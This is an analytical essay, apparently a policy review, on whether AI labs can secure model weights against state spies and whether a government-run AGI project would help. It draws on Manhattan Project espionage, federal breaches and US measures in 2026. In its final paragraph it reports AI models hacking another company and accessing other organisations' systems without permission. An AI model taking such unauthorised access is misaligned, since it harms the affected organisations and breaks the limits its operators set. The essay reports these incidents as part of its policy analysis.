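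Google DeepMind's highest recommendation is SL4, one level below SL5, and it applies to the kind of model whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most. RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's standard operations, but Aschenbrenner expects China to make this theft its top priority. Google DeepMind also follows RAND's goals without committing to RAND's specific measures, and its policy allows weaker security for a model if competitors protect similar models no better. That allowance reflects the reluctance to go first that Aschenbrenner complained about. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the stronger standard but criticises the lack of outside accountability. The levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and outsiders can't learn from them how secure Google is today.

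On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that outside security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below it. Either way, neither company could reliably stop a skilled state team on an ordinary assignment. Harjas recounts that the security startup Hacktron had broken into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

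Progress seems to have been slow. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. If both assessments are right, two of the richest labs advanced by at most about one level in the following 18 months.

Aschenbrenner was right that the labs were far from being able to resist a state, and they still are. But Thiergart thinks only SL5 needs industry and government to build the solution together. If she is right, companies could move from SL3 to SL4 themselves but have not yet spent enough money or accepted enough inconvenience to do it. A law or a condition on federal contracts could change that without a government project.

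### What it would cost

Aschenbrenner assumed the 10% slowdown in his example, and RAND's experts could not agree on how large the slowdown would really be. They disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

Thiergart thinks some government methods would be impractical for the industry because American security clearances take too long and strict separation between teams would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. A government project would probably rely on the same clearances and separation, so its research could slow down more than a private lab's. The SL5 draft tries to reduce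 these problems by allowing secure offices in cities such as San Francisco. It would also let AI models run unreviewed experiments on confined machines outside the Weight Enclaves, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted several people to approve any code before it ran.

The draft's ban on interactive coding inside the enclaves would hurt some safety research more than other work. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need direct access to its weights, and they would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it. This would slow them down because they often work by trying something, looking at the result and trying again. Aschenbrenner wants a secure lead partly to give safety researchers more time, but they would spend some of that time waiting for approval.

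Selling access to an SL5 model is even harder, because customers need a connection to it. RAND's researchers exempted models in public use from full isolation and called for new hardware to protect them. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could serve a model at all under SL5.

As a rough calculation, suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the enclave lets out 100 kilobytes a second. That limit would allow about 25,000 tokens of text a second, and a thief using the whole connection would need about 230 days to copy the weights. But a popular service might need 10 million tokens a second, or 40 megabytes, and at that rate the same theft would take about 14 hours. The company could divide the service among many enclaves, each with its own limit, but it would then have many copies of the weights to guard. Spotting the theft in so much traffic would also be hard. FAI's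 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

A lab could keep its best model inside the airgap and sell weaker ones. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to become more attractive as AI automates research, because a model's work inside the lab will then be worth more than the revenue from selling it. Until then, the lab would give up revenue and could lose customers to competitors who kept selling their best models. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also warns that stronger security could cost the companies heavily. A government could afford to fund a model that isn't sold. This is a better reason for state involvement than a lack of expertise at the companies, though a subsidy or a large contract would also make up for the lost revenue.

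### The trading firms

Airgaps and limits on outgoing data do much less to protect training methods. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), those methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a spy could learn some of them by glimpsing a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate five-level scale.

Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms keep their secrets despite having much the same problem, which is reasonable evidence that AI labs could resist ordinary economic espionage. He also thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, which is few enough to vet and watch closely.

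AI labs would still find some of the trading firms' security methods hard to copy. Trading firms often pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months, until what they know is out of date. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most such agreements. A trading firm can also detect a leak more easily, because its profits tend to fall when a competitor copies its strategy. If China copied a training method, the American lab would see only that Chinese models had improved, which could have other causes.

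The comparison with trading firms doesn't show whether a company could withstand a state's full effort, because those firms are not known to have faced one. Their rivals want to make money and have to worry about lawsuits. An intelligence service can threaten an employee's family abroad, spend years placing a recruit and ignore American courts. The firms' record suggests that AI labs could keep their methods from competitors and ordinary spies if they tried much harder, but it isn't evidence that the labs could stop China's best spies.

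## Whether governments keep secrets better, and what Washington has done

Aschenbrenner models The Project, the government-led AGI effort he expects, on the Manhattan Project. That history supports his argument less than he needs, because the scientists he praises for keeping a secret did so privately, and the government programme that followed leaked badly.

### The atomic secrets

Fermi was a professor at Columbia University when he withheld his graphite measurements in 1940. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him to do so without any order from officials, two years before the US Army took over bomb research. Bothe's later error came from impurities in his graphite, which absorbed neutrons and made it look useless for a reactor. The heavy water that the Germans used instead came from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs attacked in 1943. The historian Mark Walker has questioned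 how much the secrecy mattered, arguing that German army scientists learned about the impurities and still thought pure graphite too expensive. At most, the episode shows that a few scientists who trust each other can keep a valuable result secret.

The Manhattan Project had fences, armed guards and mail censors, and its workers were supposed to know only what their own jobs required. Still, at least two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, spied for the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, who had joined the laboratory at 18, approached Soviet intelligence in the autumn of 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Neither knew the other was spying. Soviet scientists tested a close copy of that bomb in August 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged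 that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies.

Saving two or three years would matter far more in the AGI race Aschenbrenner describes, where he thinks a lead of months could be decisive. The Soviet Union also still had to build reactors and factories after it stole bomb designs, whereas a country with enough computing power could run stolen model weights at once.

British officials cleared Fuchs, and the Americans accepted their word when he joined the Manhattan Project with other British scientists after the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner offers that agreement as a model for a coalition of democracies that would develop superintelligence together. Such a coalition would add money and talent, but each member would bring staff whom its own officials had vetted.

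Legal powers didn't always help either. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years in a British prison. American codebreakers identified Hall from Soviet cables, but prosecutors never charged him, largely because using the cables in court would have revealed that the United States could read them.

The Manhattan Project's security had real value, since it kept the work from Germany and Japan. But it failed against the Soviet Union, the one country that had sympathisers among the scientists.

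### Later breaches

Aschenbrenner himself cites the theft of 22 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, which then kept the files on applicants for security clearances. The government disclosed the theft in 2015, and American officials blamed China. Many of the files contained applicants' answers about their debts, drug use and foreign relatives. An AGI project would have to collect the same information about its researchers, and a spy service that stole it would know whom to bribe or threaten.

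Two other losses involved software that, like model weights, would work as well for a thief as for its owner. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied many of the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. The CIA's review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers added that the CIA might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them. Around the same time, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

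Famous failures make the state's record look worse than it is, because people hear less about the secrets it keeps. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before the Pentagon admitted in 1988 that it existed. Lockheed, a private company, had designed and built it under government security rules. That case supports the contractor version of The Project, but it equally supports leaving the research with companies and imposing government security rules on them.

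Aschenbrenner concedes that the state's record is imperfect and bases his argument on its legal powers, which are greater than a company's. A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes, while Ding got less than one year for stealing from Google. But the CIA and the NSA already had these powers when they lost their tools. Washington could also use many of them to protect a private lab. None of these cases shows that security would improve if the government ran the research.

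### The Gladstone study

Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI and national security, made the most detailed public attempt to plan a secure national project. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former state hackers and data centre builders. They also toured data centres with former special forces operators.

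They concluded that all the leading American labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese Communist Party spies have got in. During an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. If the insiders were right, the publicly known thefts are a small part of the total. But most of these witnesses are anonymous, the published study has redactions, and the joke is evidence only that staff expected spying. The evidence makes it likely that some labs have been penetrated, but doesn't establish that all of them have.

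Harris and Harris also acknowledge that a government project would be hard to secure. American data centres depend on key components made in China, many of which a spy service could alter for surveillance or sabotage. Most AI chips are manufactured and packaged in Taiwan. Moving this production to the United States would take years, and a project that started with the parts now on sale might install Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centres. They think the risk can be reduced, though only through hard trade-offs. Aschenbrenner wants the trillion-dollar cluster built "in record-speed", which would leave less time to replace or inspect the parts.

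Staffing presents a similar choice. According to the study, Chinese nationals make up a large fraction of the researchers in leading labs, and Beijing puts pressure on people with family or money in China. But a project that excluded them would lose much of its talent. The Manhattan Project accepted that kind of risk. Fermi was still a citizen of Italy, an enemy country, when he ran the first reactor in December 1942. Excluding foreign citizens would not have kept out Hall, the spy, who was born in New York.

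Harris and Harris nevertheless agree with Aschenbrenner on urgency, and one of their arguments strengthens his. They argue that because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies can, the Chinese government may at times know more about a lab's latest work than the US government does. A former researcher also told them that labs tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Requiring labs to report to the government and protecting whistleblowers would solve much of this problem, and many of the study's recommendations could be carried out without a national project.

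### Objections to a single project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the labs would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society. Competing labs limit one another's influence, and a government outside the labs can restrain them all. Merging them would remove the competition and give the government a stake in the project it is supposed to restrain.

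The law might already allow a president to do this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the supply of essential goods and compel companies to accept contracts. By taking the computing power needed for advanced training runs, the government might in effect ban such runs outside its own project without nationalising any company.

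Aschenbrenner trusts the long-standing restraints on state power, such as generals who refuse illegal orders, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. But a general's refusal matters because a president needs people to carry out orders. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help, since AI would have replaced most of them. A president commanding the same AI might not need soldiers either. His argument is a good reason to distrust private control, but it doesn't show that the old restraints would work on a government with superintelligence.

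The project might also provoke the danger it is meant to prevent. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls his forecast "performative" because describing AI as a contest for national survival encourages governments to treat it as one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage American data centres rather than let the United States build a decisive weapon. Aschenbrenner argues that China will race anyway once it understands what is at stake, and that only a state can protect the sites. He would also offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. This would satisfy Beijing only if it trusted a promise from a country about to gain overwhelming military power. Private labs could be sabotaged too, but an openly military project would give China a clearer reason to attack,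 and to do so sooner.

Merging the labs has the advantage of leaving China fewer targets. Suppose China needs to steal from only one of four equally advanced labs, and has an independent 20% chance of success at each. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. For the four labs together to match a single project with a 10% risk, each would have to cut its risk to about 2.6%. However, a single project would attract all of China's effort, and a successful spy there would find every lab's best methods in one place. An attack that destroyed the site could also stop the entire American programme.

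The main alternative is to leave several labs in private hands, hold all of them to a demanding security standard and give them state help with vetting, testing and intelligence. This would avoid most of the concentration of power and could start sooner than a merger. Thieves would still have several labs to target, and any methods the labs share would be only as secure as the weakest lab. Hadshar and Davidson thought the effect of merging on security was unclear for related reasons. A government could also move to a single project later, but it might find a merged project hard to break up.

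### What Washington had done by December 2026

The government became much more involved in AI during 2026, mainly by testing models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the examinations.

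An executive order of 2 June led to a wider review scheme. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the scheme was voluntary and that only participating companies would know the details. A group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), models would spend a reported 30-day review in high-security environments that log access in detail, and the companies' own employees would have limited access. Aschenbrenner wanted controls of this kind. But if a lab has already been using a model for its research, a review before release comes late, because he most fears theft during that earlier period.

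On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. It therefore covers ordinary chatbots. The order creates no programme to build the much more capable systems that Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

The same day, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page accord calls for four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The cybersecurity terms he describes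 cover dangers from the models themselves, including hacking other systems, and none requires companies to protect their weights or methods from spies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is a task force that coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers and religious groups, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that lost the clearance files. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*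 (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group told labs to report incidents and started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so the deadline falls around February 2027.

Congress had passed none of the three main proposals to regulate advanced AI by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each leave companies to build the models, but would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies.

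None of these measures amounts to The Project even under Aschenbrenner's loose definition, which a defence contract or a joint venture could meet.

| Measure in 2026 | Government's role | The Project, loosely defined? |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access agreements and review scheme | Tests models before release | No |
| Order renaming AI | Changes official wording | No |
| White House accord | Obtains voluntary promises | No |
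| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy under the intelligence chief | No, though it could plan such a project |
| Bills in Congress | Would regulate private developers | No, even if they passed |

Aschenbrenner also made a vaguer prediction, that the national security state would get "very heavily involved" in one form or another. Clayton's appointment is a step in that direction, but counting it as success would make the prediction almost impossible to get wrong. A contract for labs to build their most advanced models for the government, a merger, or a large appropriation for a shared cluster would be much better evidence.

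Aschenbrenner expected The Project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so his deadline hasn't passed. He also expected officials to move late and suddenly, as they did with Covid in March 2020. The atomic programme also began slowly. A government committee set up in 1939 gave Fermi only $6,000, and the full effort started in December 1941. A defender of the forecast could compare the Super Intelligence Force to that committee.

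Washington's response to one of the triggers Aschenbrenner expected counts against his argument. He thought that AI autonomously hacking critical systems might frighten the government into action. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Duball credits the Hugging Face incident with setting off the latest push for safety, which produced the voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Aschenbrenner's other likely trigger, the public discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated a leading lab, had not occurred by early December.
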